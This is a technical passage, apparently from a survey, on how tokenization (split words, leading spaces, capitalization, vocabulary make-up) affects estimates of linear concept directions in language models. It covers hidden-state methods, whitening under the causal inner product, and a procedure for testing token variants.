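A failed split changes what the model predicts next. The model's top prediction matched the one for the unsplit word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest cosines, and 24% of the time among the lowest fifth.

The most natural way to split a word is not always the best. For "advanced", ad + vanced gave almost the same predictions as the whole word, while advance + d led the model to predict "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". In a list of past-tense pairs, the hidden state from a split like advance + d would represent the start of a new word more than the past tense.

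Busigin and Pinter could tell successful and failed splits apart early on. They subtracted the average hidden state of failed splits from that of successful ones, much like estimating a concept direction. In Llama-2-7B, a successful split scored higher on this direction than a failed one 94% of the time. The test used only the best and worst fifths of the splits, so borderline cases would be harder to tell apart.

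By inference, such a direction poses a risk for concept directions. If the second word in each pair is usually the split one and the model often fails to assemble it, the difference vectors share a shift from successful to failed assembly. Averaging would keep this shift, just as it keeps a repeated leading space. The tokenization component can therefore remain in hidden states even when the token identities are gone.

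A researcher could use the success direction to remove badly assembled words, but no study has yet shown that this works for words that the tokenizer always splits, where it is most needed. Busigin and Pinter excluded these words because the measurements require a single-token version for comparison. Failures may be less common for these words because the model has seen them split in the same way throughout training.

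### Turning a hidden state into a new row

A hidden state can also help create a vocabulary row for a split word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this as a way to add words to Llama-2-7B without changing the rest of the model. For each split word, they took the hidden state from the first layer where the model could repeat the word. They used existing single-token entries to fit one rotation from that layer's hidden states to the embedding table and another to the unembedding table. They then applied both rotations to the new word's hidden state and briefly trained a small correction shared by all the new rows.

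They compared the results with rows made by averaging the word's tokens and training the same kind of correction. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted a new word as one token and its accuracy over all tokens.

| Text | New words: averaged rows | New words: hidden states | All tokens: original model | All tokens: averaged rows | All tokens: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
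| English Wikipedia | 7.1% | 17.1% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 12.3% | 18.0% | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 11.7% | 40.2% | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Rows based on hidden states were better on all three texts, and much better in Arabic, where LLaMA-2 splits words into many pieces. This is direct evidence that the average of a word's token rows is a poor substitute for the word's own row, at least for prediction.

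For concept directions, the method would put "princess" in the same coordinates as "prince", so their rows could be meaningfully subtracted. The difference would give the exact log-odds between the two tokens in the enlarged model, but not between the two words in the original model, which still generates "princess" in several steps. The method also leaves out every word the model cannot repeat, so the resulting pair list would still favor words the model handles well.

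### Separating meaning from spelling

A hidden state that represents the whole word still contains information about its written form. This may be why Feucht and colleagues, in their later work on analogies, got better results after transforming the hidden states. They placed each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and used the hidden state at the word's last token. For capital cities, the transformation that emphasizes meaning raised accuracy from 47% to 80%, about the same accuracy the model reached when it answered the question after seeing five examples.

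Each attention head h has two weight matrices, V_h and O_h, and their product determines what information the head copies. The researchers added up the products for the 80 heads that copy meaning most strongly:

L = Σ O_h V_h

Multiplying a hidden state by L mainly keeps the information that these heads read. Since L is linear, multiplying two words' hidden states by L and then subtracting gives the same result as subtracting first and then multiplying. A researcher can therefore apply L directly to a concept direction already estimated from hidden states.

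A second transformation, built from heads that copy literal tokens, worked better for changes in spelling, such as "quick" to "quickly". Plural nouns worked with either transformation. Third-person verb forms, such as "searches", worked only with the second, possibly because they depend more on grammatical agreement than on meaning.

These results offer a way to check what a direction represents. If a plural direction loses most of its length under the first transformation but not the second, it probably reflects the added "s" more than the idea of several objects. The comparison needs a baseline, because the two transformations may shorten all vectors by different amounts.

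Neither transformation completely isolates meaning or spelling. Both matrices have full rank, so neither removes any direction. But keeping only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy on the main tasks, so the useful information occupies a fairly small part of the space. The accuracy figures also depend on a limited choice of answers, since the correct word only had to be the nearest among the words in the same task.

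### Directions from differences between activations

Another approach compares a model's hidden states, or activations, for contrasting texts instead of using vocabulary pairs. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) want directions for concepts such as truthfulness, which no pair of tokens captures. They add that token pairs are ambiguous, since the step from "king" to "queen" could mean a change from male to female, from words starting with "k" to words starting with "q", or from one playing card to the next lower one.

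Their method takes the difference dᵢ between the hidden states for each pair of texts, scales it to length 1, and adds up the results:

direction ∝ Σ dᵢ / length of dᵢ

The direction of the averaged scaled differences is the maximum likelihood estimate if those differences scatter evenly around one direction, following a standard distribution for points on a sphere. Scaling gives every pair the same weight. In a plain average, a pair with a large tokenization mismatch could count more because its difference vector is longer. The scaled and plain averages gave very similar directions for the two concepts examined, truthfulness and utility.

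Six questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, were enough to estimate a direction for truthfulness. Using this direction to choose answers raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 31.0% with ordinary prompting to 59.7%. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, gave 58.2% with the same examples, so most of the gain came from using hidden states and not from the new way of combining the differences.

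Nguyen and Leng also applied the method to Park and colleagues' word pairs, adding a space after each word and taking the hidden state at the space. This removes one mismatch, because the final token is the same for both words and their hidden states can differ only because of the preceding text. Moving LLaMA-2's last-layer state along the resulting male⇒female direction raised "queen" relative to "king", and moving it along the lower⇒upper direction raised "King".

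With principal component analysis, both moves had the opposite of the intended effect. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a researcher can correct this by reversing the component. Reversing it would not fix French⇒Spanish, however, which changed the capitalization when it should have had no effect.

The method accepts words of any length, but the experiment used word pairs that had already passed the single-token filter, so it does not show how well the method works for "princess".

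### Reading out multi-token concepts

Gong and colleagues developed a method for building vectors for whole phrases as well as split words. This method gave the near-perfect results in their test with "air" and "port". They insert a concept into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. They subtract the usual hidden state at each position, then average the results over selected tokens in the sentence about Paris.

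The sentence about Paris is the same for every concept, so the vectors come from the same tokens whether the concept has one token or four. The subtraction also removes much of what the prompt contributes, which adding a space after each word does not do.

Their main purpose is to find concepts that a model uses but does not write. For example, a model asked to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should represent "black hole" internally before it outputs "event horizon". A method that reads out single tokens can find "black" but cannot distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee". Concept Lens, the new method, generates possible phrases from such first tokens, builds a vector for each, and compares it with the hidden state under study.

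Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 questions of this kind in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of questions on average when they used J-lens to find the first tokens, and for 54.5% when they used R-lens, a newer variant. A method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts reached 21.7%. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was never generated. When the researchers added it to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten 80% to 99% of the time. The true success rate is hard to know because a model may answer some questions without representing the expected concept.

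They also replaced one concept with another inside the model by removing the original concept's component from the hidden state and adding the new concept's vector. The answer that fits the new concept then appeared among the ten most likely tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, compared with at most 5% when they added a random vector of the same size. The vectors therefore affect what the model does, rather than just correlating with it.

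The experiment swaps whole concepts and does not estimate a direction such as male⇒female from many pairs. A reasonable next step would be to subtract the vector for "prince" from the vector for "princess", since the same procedure produces both.

### What a hidden state adds

Three things influence hidden states but not vocabulary rows. The first is context. Feucht and colleagues found that analogies between countries and currencies worked much worse without an introductory phrase, perhaps because a word like "real" is not recognizable as a currency on its own. Using the same phrase for every word helps, but the phrase affects words differently, so subtraction removes only the shared part of its effect. Busigin and Pinter's success direction, estimated from isolated words, still worked for words in sentences at an early layer but became much less accurate in deeper layers as context accumulated.

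Position can reintroduce the effect of token counts. In GPT-2, as Kamoda and colleagues write it, the input at position i is the sum of the token's embedding row and a learned position vector pᵢ. The following is a derivation. If "prince" occupies position 5 and "princess" occupies positions 5 and 6, the difference between their last tokens at the input is

e(cess) − e(▁prince) + p₆ − p₅,

where e is the embedding row. In a list where the second word is always one token longer, the term p₆ − p₅ repeats in every pair. Starting the longer word one position earlier would remove it. Llama models do not add position vectors, but position still influences their attention.

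The third influence is the choice of layer. The best layer for recovering a word depends on the model and on how the tokenizer splits the word, so a single layer may suit some words in a list better than others. Choosing the layer that gives the best result also requires testing it on a separate set of word pairs.

A direction made from hidden states doesn't run between vocabulary vectors, so it loses the exact log-odds interpretation. The model uses the hidden state after "princess" to predict what comes next, not to predict "princess" itself. If a researcher changes an earlier layer, the later layers transform the change, and its effect depends on the text. Nguyen and Leng's result for "queen" and "king" suggests that the two kinds of direction can agree, but researchers have to measure the agreement for each concept.

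## How the vocabulary enters the inner product

Tokenization can affect a concept direction even if every word pair is clean, because the causal inner product depends on the whole vocabulary. It uses the covariance matrix

Cov(γ) = (1/V) Σ (γ(y) − μ)(γ(y) − μ)ᵀ,

where V is the number of tokens, μ is the average unembedding row, and the sum runs over every token y. Since each token counts once, a single byte or a word piece has as much weight as ▁the, and a word with four space and case variants has four times the weight of a word with one entry. Adding a thousand Chinese tokens to a vocabulary would therefore change the measured angle between male⇒female and singular⇒plural, even if every English row stayed the same.

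### Words in the theory, tokens in the estimate

Park and colleagues justify the formula with an argument about words. If you draw a word at random and learn that it is French, you learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They specify that the draw is from the vocabulary because language and gender could easily be correlated in running text. But the vocabulary consists of tokens, so a random draw often gives a word piece with no gender and no clear language. Some token properties are also correlated for reasons unrelated to meaning. For example, Chinese tokens rarely begin with a space.

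Such a correlation changes the angle between the two properties' directions. Suppose that a token's row is the sum of a vector a if the token begins with a space, a vector b if the token is Chinese, and a remainder unrelated to both properties. Let C be the 2-by-2 covariance matrix of the two properties across the vocabulary. If the remainder varies little along a and b, their causal inner products are approximately the entries of C⁻¹. The cosine between a and b is then approximately −ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two properties. If half of all tokens begin with a space and another 5% are Chinese, ρ is about −0.23, so the cosine is about 0.23. This overlap comes from the make-up of the vocabulary and would appear even if a and b were at right angles in the original coordinates.

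Park and colleagues checked their assumption by scoring all 32,000 LLaMA-2 tokens on pairs of concepts. The scores were uncorrelated for concepts that can vary independently and correlated for others. However, this adds no evidence beyond the inner products themselves. They computed each score by multiplying a row by Cov(γ)⁻¹g, where g is the concept direction, so the covariance between the scores for g and h is

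gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ h = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ h,

which is the causal inner product of g and h.

### How whitening limits a shared property

Whitening compresses directions in which the rows vary a lot and expands directions in which they vary little, as *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) explains. Afterward, the rows have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) notes that their average squared length is exactly d, the number of entries in a row.

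These facts limit how far apart whitening can leave two groups of tokens. The following is a derivation. Suppose that a fraction p of the vocabulary has some property, such as a leading space, and let D be the whitened distance between the average row with the property and the average row without it. Along the line through the two averages, the total variance is 1. The difference between the groups accounts for p(1 − p)D² of it, and this part cannot exceed the total, so

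D² ≤ 1/(p(1 − p)).

For comparison, the difference between two unrelated whitened rows has length about √(2d), or about 90 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. The mean of n such differences has length about √(2d/n), or 16.5 for 30 pairs. The table compares the largest possible group difference with the length of this mean. The last column gives the number of pairs at which the two are equal, assuming the mismatch occurs in every pair.

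| Share of tokens with the property | Largest group difference | Relative to scatter of 30 pairs | Pairs at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 12% | 2,048 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 20% | 737 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 61% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 191% | 8 |

A common property contributes more than a rare one to the variance that whitening removes. A leading space, which a large share of tokens have, is therefore a smaller threat under the causal inner product than under the ordinary dot product. Under the causal inner product, a rare script is a larger threat than a leading space. Suppose that two properties each shift a row by 10 units, in directions where the rows otherwise have a variance of 1. If half of the tokens have the property, the total variance in its direction is 1 + 0.25·10² = 26, and whitening reduces the shift to 10/√26, or about 2. If 1% of tokens have it, the variance is only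 about 2 and the shift is still about 7 after whitening.

A property reaches the limit only if a linear function of the row identifies it perfectly. But even a meaningless property produces some difference between the whitened averages, because the vocabulary is finite. Two random halves of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would have whitened averages about 0.7 apart. The scatter in the table is probably too large for real word pairs, since "king" and "queen" have much more in common than two random tokens. With less scatter, a mismatch would matter with fewer pairs.

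### Matched variants and the concept itself

The limit above compares everything that begins with a space with everything that does not, and the second group includes suffixes, bytes and Chinese characters. A mixed pair such as ▁queen and king depends on a narrower comparison, between the spaced and unspaced variants of the same words. The same reasoning gives a limit for any two separate groups that make up fractions p₁ and p₂ of the vocabulary:

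D² ≤ 1/p₁ + 1/p₂.

In the Llama, Qwen and Phi vocabularies that Hamilton and Mimno examined, 22% to 32% of tokens belong to a pair of space variants. Half of these tokens are in each group, so the average difference between variants is at most 3.5 to 4.3, which is still small compared with the scatter of 30 pairs. The difference can be much larger for a single word or when averaged over a short list of unusual words.

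Whitening does almost nothing to reduce the effect of a repeated token, such as the "ed" that can appear in every past-tense pair when each word is represented by its last token. A typical whitened row in LLaMA-2 has a length of about 64, and averaging over the pairs does not shorten the row of a token that appears in all of them.

The same limit applies to the target concept. If a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contained 100 male and 100 female words, the whitened difference between their averages could be as large as 25. With 5,000 singular nouns and 1,500 plural ones, the maximum would be 5.3. Whitening can therefore shrink a common grammatical concept about as much as it shrinks a leading space.

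There is some evidence that this happens. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) subtracted the unembedding rows of single-token word pairs in four models and averaged the differences for each concept. The resulting directions lay more in the high-variance part of the unembedding table, which whitening compresses, than differences between random tokens did. The comparison does not show why. The concept pairs are whole, fairly common words, while the random pairs include word pieces, so differences in frequency or spacing could contribute.

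### Causal and ordinary inner products compared

Park and colleagues compared the two inner products on their 27 concepts. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product worked fairly well in LLaMA-2. Under it, most concepts that can vary independently were nearly orthogonal, perhaps because training or initialization tends to give the rows similar variance in all directions.

The causal inner product still changed some results. It shrank the overlaps between frequent⇒infrequent and unrelated concepts, as the derivation predicts if frequency is one of the main differences between rows, which Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. English⇒French had small ordinary inner products with the other language directions, but large causal inner products with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish. It remained nearly orthogonal to German⇒Spanish, which does not involve French.

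In Gemma-2B, the choice of inner product mattered much more. The ordinary dot product did not reflect the meanings of the concepts, while the causal inner product gave a pattern similar to LLaMA-2's. Park and colleagues suggest that the zero point of Gemma's rows may be meaningful because the model uses the same table for input and output. This explanation is incomplete, because a difference vector does not depend on the zero point.

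Uneven variance is another possible explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, a later model, Acharya and colleagues found that the top tenth of directions held 40% of the total, compared with 26% to 32% in seven other models. They did not subtract the average row first, so the figures partly reflect that row's length. Sharing a table does not seem enough to cause this concentration, since SmolLM2 also shares its table and its top tenth held 27%.

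### The criticism that whitening makes everything orthogonal

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that near-orthogonality under the causal inner product results mostly from whitening and high dimension. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal. Any invented system of categories would then have the geometry the theory predicts. They illustrate this with six letters divided into "bleggs" and "rubes".

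Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so exact orthogonality is impossible, but random vectors in d dimensions already have cosines of only about 1/√d. For LLaMA-2 that is 0.016. Whitening in fact forces the tokens close to this value. By derivation, if all whitened rows have equal length, the root-mean-square cosine between different tokens is

√[(V − d)/(d(V − 1))],

or 0.015 for LLaMA-2. The formula contains only the size of the table, so it applies equally to a trained model and to random numbers.

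The critics tested this on a follow-up paper. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal". The critics' plots showed similar patterns for emotion words and for meaningless categories containing items such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". An untrained table of random rows gave the same geometry. The critics also object that joy and sadness look orthogonal after whitening, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. That result is less strange if joy and sadness are separate features, since a sentence about feelings can make both words more likely.

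The revised version of the follow-up paper added controls. Park and colleagues took 593 groups of nouns from WordNet, estimated a vector for each group from 70% of its words, and tested the vector on the rest. The test words projected onto the vector about as strongly as predicted. When they shuffled the rows among the tokens, these projections fell to nearly zero. Shuffling leaves the covariance unchanged, so the result must depend on which token has which row.

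The controls for orthogonality are less convincing. One control replaced the parent category with a random one, so the test compared a random vector v with the step from v to the child category. The cosine was far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain their result. But Lee and colleagues point out that the nonzero cosine is largely trivial. If the child vector and v are orthogonal, the cosine must be negative because the step contains −v. If they also have equal length, it is −0.71, whatever the words mean.

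A better control, the shuffled rows, also gave orthogonality at first, because every word in a child category is also in the parent category. When Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample for each category, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled rows but not for the real ones. This is evidence that the hierarchy result depends on more than dimension and overlapping lists. But the control does not isolate meaning, because shuffling also separates rows from the spacing and capitalization of their tokens. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical geometry is real but can arise from how often words appear near one another, without exactly orthogonal concept directions.

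For directions such as male⇒female, the criticism means that a near-zero product between two concepts is weak evidence. Large products are more informative, but they can also arise because two concepts share words. Many of the verb concepts do. For example, "accept" pairs with "accepts" in one list and "accepted" in another. As with a repeated "ed", the two differences can then have a cosine of 0.5 even if the rows for the three words are unrelated. Shared French words could likewise explain why English⇒French overlaps with French⇒German but not with German⇒Spanish. The leave-one-out results do not have this weakness, because unrelated differences would project to nearly zero.

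### A test across languages

If the causal inner product captures meaning better than the ordinary one, it should help match concepts between languages. Acharya and colleagues tested this in 17 models with four language pairs. They took a concept vector from one language, mapped it to the other with a fitted rotation, and measured its cosine similarity with the second language's vector for the same concept. They repeated the test after whitening each language's vectors with the covariance of that language's tokens.

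The control kept whitening's amounts of compression and expansion but applied them in random directions. If the original directions carried useful information, whitening should have done better than the control.

| Method | Better than rotation alone | Average change in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real whitening | 50.3% of 68 cases | +0.0009 |
| Random directions, same variances | 51.0% | +0.0010 |

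Both methods won only about half the time, so neither showed more than a little benefit, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from spectral regularization, meaning a general reduction of the largest variances, and not from the particular directions.

The test also differs from the theory in two ways that could hide an effect. In the theory, whitening multiplies unembedding rows by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and hidden states by the inverse, Cov(γ)^(1/2), which keeps the model's probabilities the same. The test's concept vectors came from hidden states, but the transfer formula multiplies them by Cov(γ)^(−1/2). The researchers also added 0.1 to the variance in every direction for numerical stability. If the real variances are much smaller than that, the whitening barely changes anything, which would fit the tiny changes in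 the table. The result is a reason not to assume that whitening helps with translation, but it is weak evidence about directions built from unembedding rows.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same group, weights each token's row by the probability that the model gives that token in the current context, instead of counting every token equally. Byte tokens and tokens in foreign scripts therefore have almost no influence in an ordinary English sentence.

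Part of the motivation is a gap in the earlier tests. Moving a hidden state can raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king" and leave that of "King" relative to "king" unchanged, while still shifting probability to unrelated words, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. In experiments with Gemma-3-4B, a steering method based on the weighted covariance changed the target concept while disturbing other words less than simply adding a vector did.

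The weighted covariance changes with context, so it does not give one fixed angle between two concepts. It could also make a spacing error worse. The limit 1/(p(1 − p)) still applies, but p is now the probability that the next token begins with a space. When p is 99.9%, the largest whitened difference between spaced and unspaced tokens rises from 2 to about 32. Whitening could then turn a small space component in a vocabulary direction into a large one.

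## Balancing token variants and testing a direction

Researchers can keep most of the tokenization component out of a concept direction by choosing carefully which tokens to subtract. They can match the two words of each pair in leading space, capitalization, script and number of tokens, though this leaves fewer usable pairs. Alternatively, they can include every variant of both words so that the offsets cancel in the average, but this may make the direction less precise.

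### Matching both words of a pair

Matching on the leading space probably removes few pairs in English, because common words normally have a token with a leading space. Case can be harder to match. French "ami" and German "Freund" don't match, but "Ami" and "Freund" do, if the tokenizer stores "Ami" as one token. Script can't match in a concept such as English⇒Russian. Matching on token count is the most restrictive requirement if it means keeping only single tokens, since that filter already removes most pairs for some concepts.

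This toy calculation shows when dropping mismatched pairs is worthwhile. Suppose the concept part of each difference vector has length 1, and the remainder, which is unrelated across pairs, has squared length 6. Half of the pairs also contain the same offset, perpendicular to the concept. The table gives the typical angle between the estimate and the true direction.

| Pairs available | Length of offset | Keep all pairs | Keep only matched pairs |
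|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 34° | 32° |
| 30 | 0.5 | 27° | 32° |
| 300 | 0.5 | 16° | 11° |

With 30 pairs and a small offset, matching makes the estimate worse, because the extra noise outweighs the offset. With 300 pairs, the noise is small and the offset is the main error, so matching helps.

### Including every variant

Suppose "king" and "queen" each have four tokens, one lowercase and one capitalized, each with and without a leading space. The researcher averages the four rows for each word and subtracts one average from the other. Half of each word's tokens have a space and half have a capital, so the subtraction cancels both offsets.

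The cancellation fails if one word lacks a variant that the other has. If the tokenizer has no unspaced token for "Queen", two-thirds of the remaining "queen" tokens start with a space, compared with half of the "king" tokens. The difference then contains one-sixth of the space offset and, with the opposite sign, one-sixth of the case offset. Leaving out the unspaced "King" as well restores the balance. Rarer words will tend to lack more variants, so if the second word in each pair is usually the rarer one, these leftover offsets would recur across pairs.

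Many words have several token variants. Schäfer and colleagues counted tokens as near duplicates if they differed only in spacing, capitalization or a plural ending. Merging these would remove 35% of LLaMA-2's vocabulary and 39% of Gemma 7B's.

Four variants of one pair are worth less than four different pairs, though. As a derivation, let τ² be the variance of the remainder that all variants of a pair share, such as an unrelated difference in meaning, and ω² the variance specific to each variant. With n pairs and m variants of each, the noise in the average is

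(τ² + ω²/m)/n.

If τ² and ω² are equal, using four variants instead of one reduces the noise as much as having 1.6 times as many pairs.

Including a poorly trained variant in the average can even increase the noise. In Schäfer and colleagues' experiment with interchangeable copies, frequent tokens were closer to their copies than rare tokens were to theirs, so rare tokens probably have noisier rows. If one variant has a specific variance of 1 and another has 4, their plain average has 1.25, more than the first variant alone. The researcher can give the noisier variant less weight, and the offsets still cancel if both words of a pair use the same weights.

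Including every variant does not remove a component that belongs to one side of the concept. For example, German nouns have no ordinary lower-case form to include, and "actress" contains "ess" however it is capitalized.

### Word sets from WordNet

The WordNet study by Park and colleagues combines the two approaches by using only tokens with a leading space but including several forms of each word. The researchers build each set from the words in a synset (WordNet's term for a group of synonyms) and in every more specific synset below it, so "dog" is in both the mammal set and the animal set. They add plural nouns, verb tenses, and capitalized and lower-case versions. They keep a set only if at least 50 of its words are in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which leaves 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets.

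Each set defines a single attribute, such as being an animal, rather than a contrast between paired words, so a word needs no counterpart to be useful. However, without pairs, the sets don't control for other differences between words. A researcher could get a male⇒female direction by subtracting a male set's vector from a female set's vector, but nothing ensures that the two sets have the same share of plural or capitalized words.

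To estimate an attribute's vector, Park and colleagues first whiten the rows and then use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction that separates two groups. Let m be the average whitened row in the set and C the covariance of the rows within it. The estimator has two steps:

v = C⁻¹m / length of C⁻¹m

ℓ = (v·m) v

The first step finds the direction, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the set's words differ from one another. The second step sets the vector's length to the words' average projection onto v. Dividing a word's inner product with ℓ by the squared length of ℓ then gives a score that averages 1 for the words used in the estimate. Words without the attribute should score about 0.

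A set can have as few as 50 words, while each row has 2,048 entries, so the data can't determine C directly. Park and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the estimated variances toward a common value. They also tried using the plain average m, but its scores varied more from word to word.

We infer that this estimator should treat capitals and leading spaces differently. The set contains both capitalized and lower-case forms, so the case offset adds to the variance within the set, and the estimator gives that direction less weight. Every token in the set has a leading space, so the space offset adds no variance within the set but shifts its average away from that of the whole vocabulary.

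Suppose a set's vectors average 3 along the attribute, with a variance of 1, and 0.8 along the space direction, with a variance of 0.36. The plain average is then 15 degrees from the attribute. The discriminant direction divides each average by its variance, giving components of 3 and 2.2, so it is 37 degrees from the attribute. Shrinkage would reduce this effect, and subtracting one set's vector from another's would remove much of it. But for single attributes, part of the gap between test words and random tokens may come from the leading space.

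Park and colleagues also tested contrasts between sets. Moving Gemma's final hidden state along plant⇒animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by an average of only −0.06, but with the same standard deviation, so some individual pairs moved considerably. The sets mix singular and plural words, and lowercase and capitalized ones, so grouping the pairs by form would show how much of this spread comes from word form. The test had no held-out words because its vectors came from the full sets.

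### Held-out words and their variants

The main test used 70% of each set's words for the estimate, and the held-out words scored close to 1. However, a set can contain "tiger", "Tiger", "tigers" and "Tigers", and a random split can divide these forms between the training and test groups. Park and colleagues describe no step to prevent this. If the split assigns each form independently, a test word with three other forms has at least one of them in the training group 97% of the time.

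The following derivation estimates how much this could matter. Take a meaningless set of unrelated words, each with k forms, and suppose that the rows for two forms of a word have a cosine of ρ, while rows for different words are at right angles. If the researcher uses the plain average as the vector, the expected test score is about

q/(1 + q), where q = 0.7(k − 1)ρ.

With four forms and a cosine of 0.4, a set with no common meaning still gets a score of 0.46. Scores in the real test are about 1, so this effect probably can't explain the whole result. The discriminant estimator could give a different score.

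The control with shuffled rows would not reveal the problem, because shuffling also breaks the similarity between forms of a word. Shuffling therefore differs from using random categories when sets include several forms of each word, although Park describes the two as equivalent in a reply to critics of the study. Park's example of a random category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running". With several forms of each word, it would also contain "Sandwich", whose row is similar to that of "sandwich", while shuffling gives the two forms unrelated rows.

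It would be better to keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split and to move them together in the shuffle, for example by giving the rows for "tiger" and "Tiger" to "copper" and "Copper". The nonsense categories in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, each with about 100 unrelated objects, could serve as another control. Testing on held-out words from these categories would show how much of the score comes from repeated word forms.

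In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart select words more strictly, keeping a noun only if it matches a string in Gemma's vocabulary and has a single sense among the candidates. This limits the size of the test, so their main experiments use trees of 15 words, the largest for which they could find enough examples.

In a leave-one-out test on word pairs, if the list contains both king–queen and King–Queen, a researcher has to leave out both when testing either one.

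### A test for token variants

A researcher can check how much a direction depends on token variants in five steps.

1. **Tabulate the tokenization of every pair.** For each word, record the leading space, capitalization, script and number of tokens. A difference that usually goes the same way, such as a second word that is often split, will leave an offset in the average.
2. **Estimate the direction separately from each variant.** For English, this gives up to four estimates: lower case and capitalized, each with and without a leading space. Every estimate should draw on the same word list, or a difference between lists could look like an effect of the variant.
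3. **Compare the estimates.** Calculate the cosine between each two estimates, using the same inner product throughout, and correct it for sampling noise.
4. **Project pairs of one variant onto the direction from another.** For example, project King–Queen onto a direction estimated from lower-case pairs, leaving out king–queen. If these projections are about as large as those within one variant, the direction transfers. This step can also identify individual pairs that behave differently, such as a name that is also an ordinary word.
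5. **Remove the mean variant offset and measure the change.** To estimate the space offset, average γ(▁w) − γ(w) over many words outside the list. The case offset works the same way.

For the last step, the researcher can either subtract the offset from each mismatched pair or remove the direction's whole component along the offset. Removing the whole component can also remove part of the concept. As a toy example, suppose the concept difference is (2, 1) and the space offset is (0, 2). A pair with a space only on the second word then has a difference of (2, 3). Subtracting the offset restores (2, 1), but removing the whole second coordinate gives (2, 0), which is 27 degrees away from the concept difference.

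Removing the whole component along the mean offset is still a useful diagnostic. A direction built from matched pairs should barely change unless its concept is related to the offset, as German is to capitalization. The intervention on "king" and "King" in LLaMA-2 checked the overlap between gender and case for one word, whereas a mean offset averages over many words.

### Correcting for sampling noise

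The directions for two token variants can differ because the variants represent the concept differently, or because each direction is estimated from a short list of pairs. To separate these causes, a researcher needs to know each estimate's reliability, which is the expected cosine between it and a second estimate from the same number of new pairs of the same kind.

As a derivation, write the two estimates as t₁ + e₁ and t₂ + e₂, where t₁ and t₂ are what an endless list would give and e₁ and e₂ are noise. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, it lengthens both vectors but adds nothing on average to their product. Each reliability r is then the share of the squared length that is not noise, and

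cosine of t₁ and t₂ ≈ observed cosine / √(r₁r₂).

Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. For example, suppose the directions from spaced and unspaced pairs have a cosine of 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.65. The corrected cosine is 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. Even if the underlying directions were identical, the expected cosine would be only 0.65, so noise explains 0.35 of the 0.40 gap between the observed cosine and 1. The correction reduces the estimated angle between the directions from 53 degrees to about 23.

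Reliability can be measured by splitting the pairs for one variant into random halves, estimating a direction from each half, and averaging the cosine between the two directions over many splits. If the average is h, the reliability of the full list is 2h/(1 + h), so an average of 0.48 gives 0.65. In the toy list used for matching, where the remainder had a squared length of 6, reliability is 0.65 with 11 pairs and 0.88 with 46.

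The correction's most important assumption is that the noise in the two estimates is unrelated, which is unlikely if both use the same words. Any difference in meaning between "king" and "queen" beyond the concept being tested would appear in both the spaced and the unspaced pair. If such differences contributed 0.10 of the observed 0.60, the corrected cosine would be 0.50/0.65, or 0.77, an angle of about 40 degrees.

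A researcher can avoid this by estimating one variant's direction from half of the words and the other variant's direction from the other half. The researcher should then divide the cosine between these two directions by the reliability of a half list, which is the cosine between directions estimated from the two halves using the same variant. In the example, 0.44 divided by 0.48 again gives 0.92.

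The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent samples of the concept, so no word should appear in more than one pair. It treats the reliability as known, but 11 pairs give only a rough estimate of it. With a reliability of 0.75 instead of 0.65, the corrected cosine would be 0.80, and with 0.60 it would be 1. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the words would give a range for the corrected cosine.

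A direction can be highly reliable and still reflect spelling as well as meaning. If the second word of every pair ends in "ess", every half list and every variant will contain that ending, which raises both the reliability and the agreement between variants.

### Related measurements

No published study seems to have compared concept directions built from lower-case and capitalized tokens, and the closest results conflict. If capitalization adds nearly the same offset to every word, as Reif and colleagues' results suggest, the two directions should be similar. They also modified Llama 3 8B to build word forms from base words and offsets, and it performed as well as the original on a range of English tasks. But *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* cites unrelated case variants from Chai and colleagues, which would suggest a cosine near zero between the two directions.

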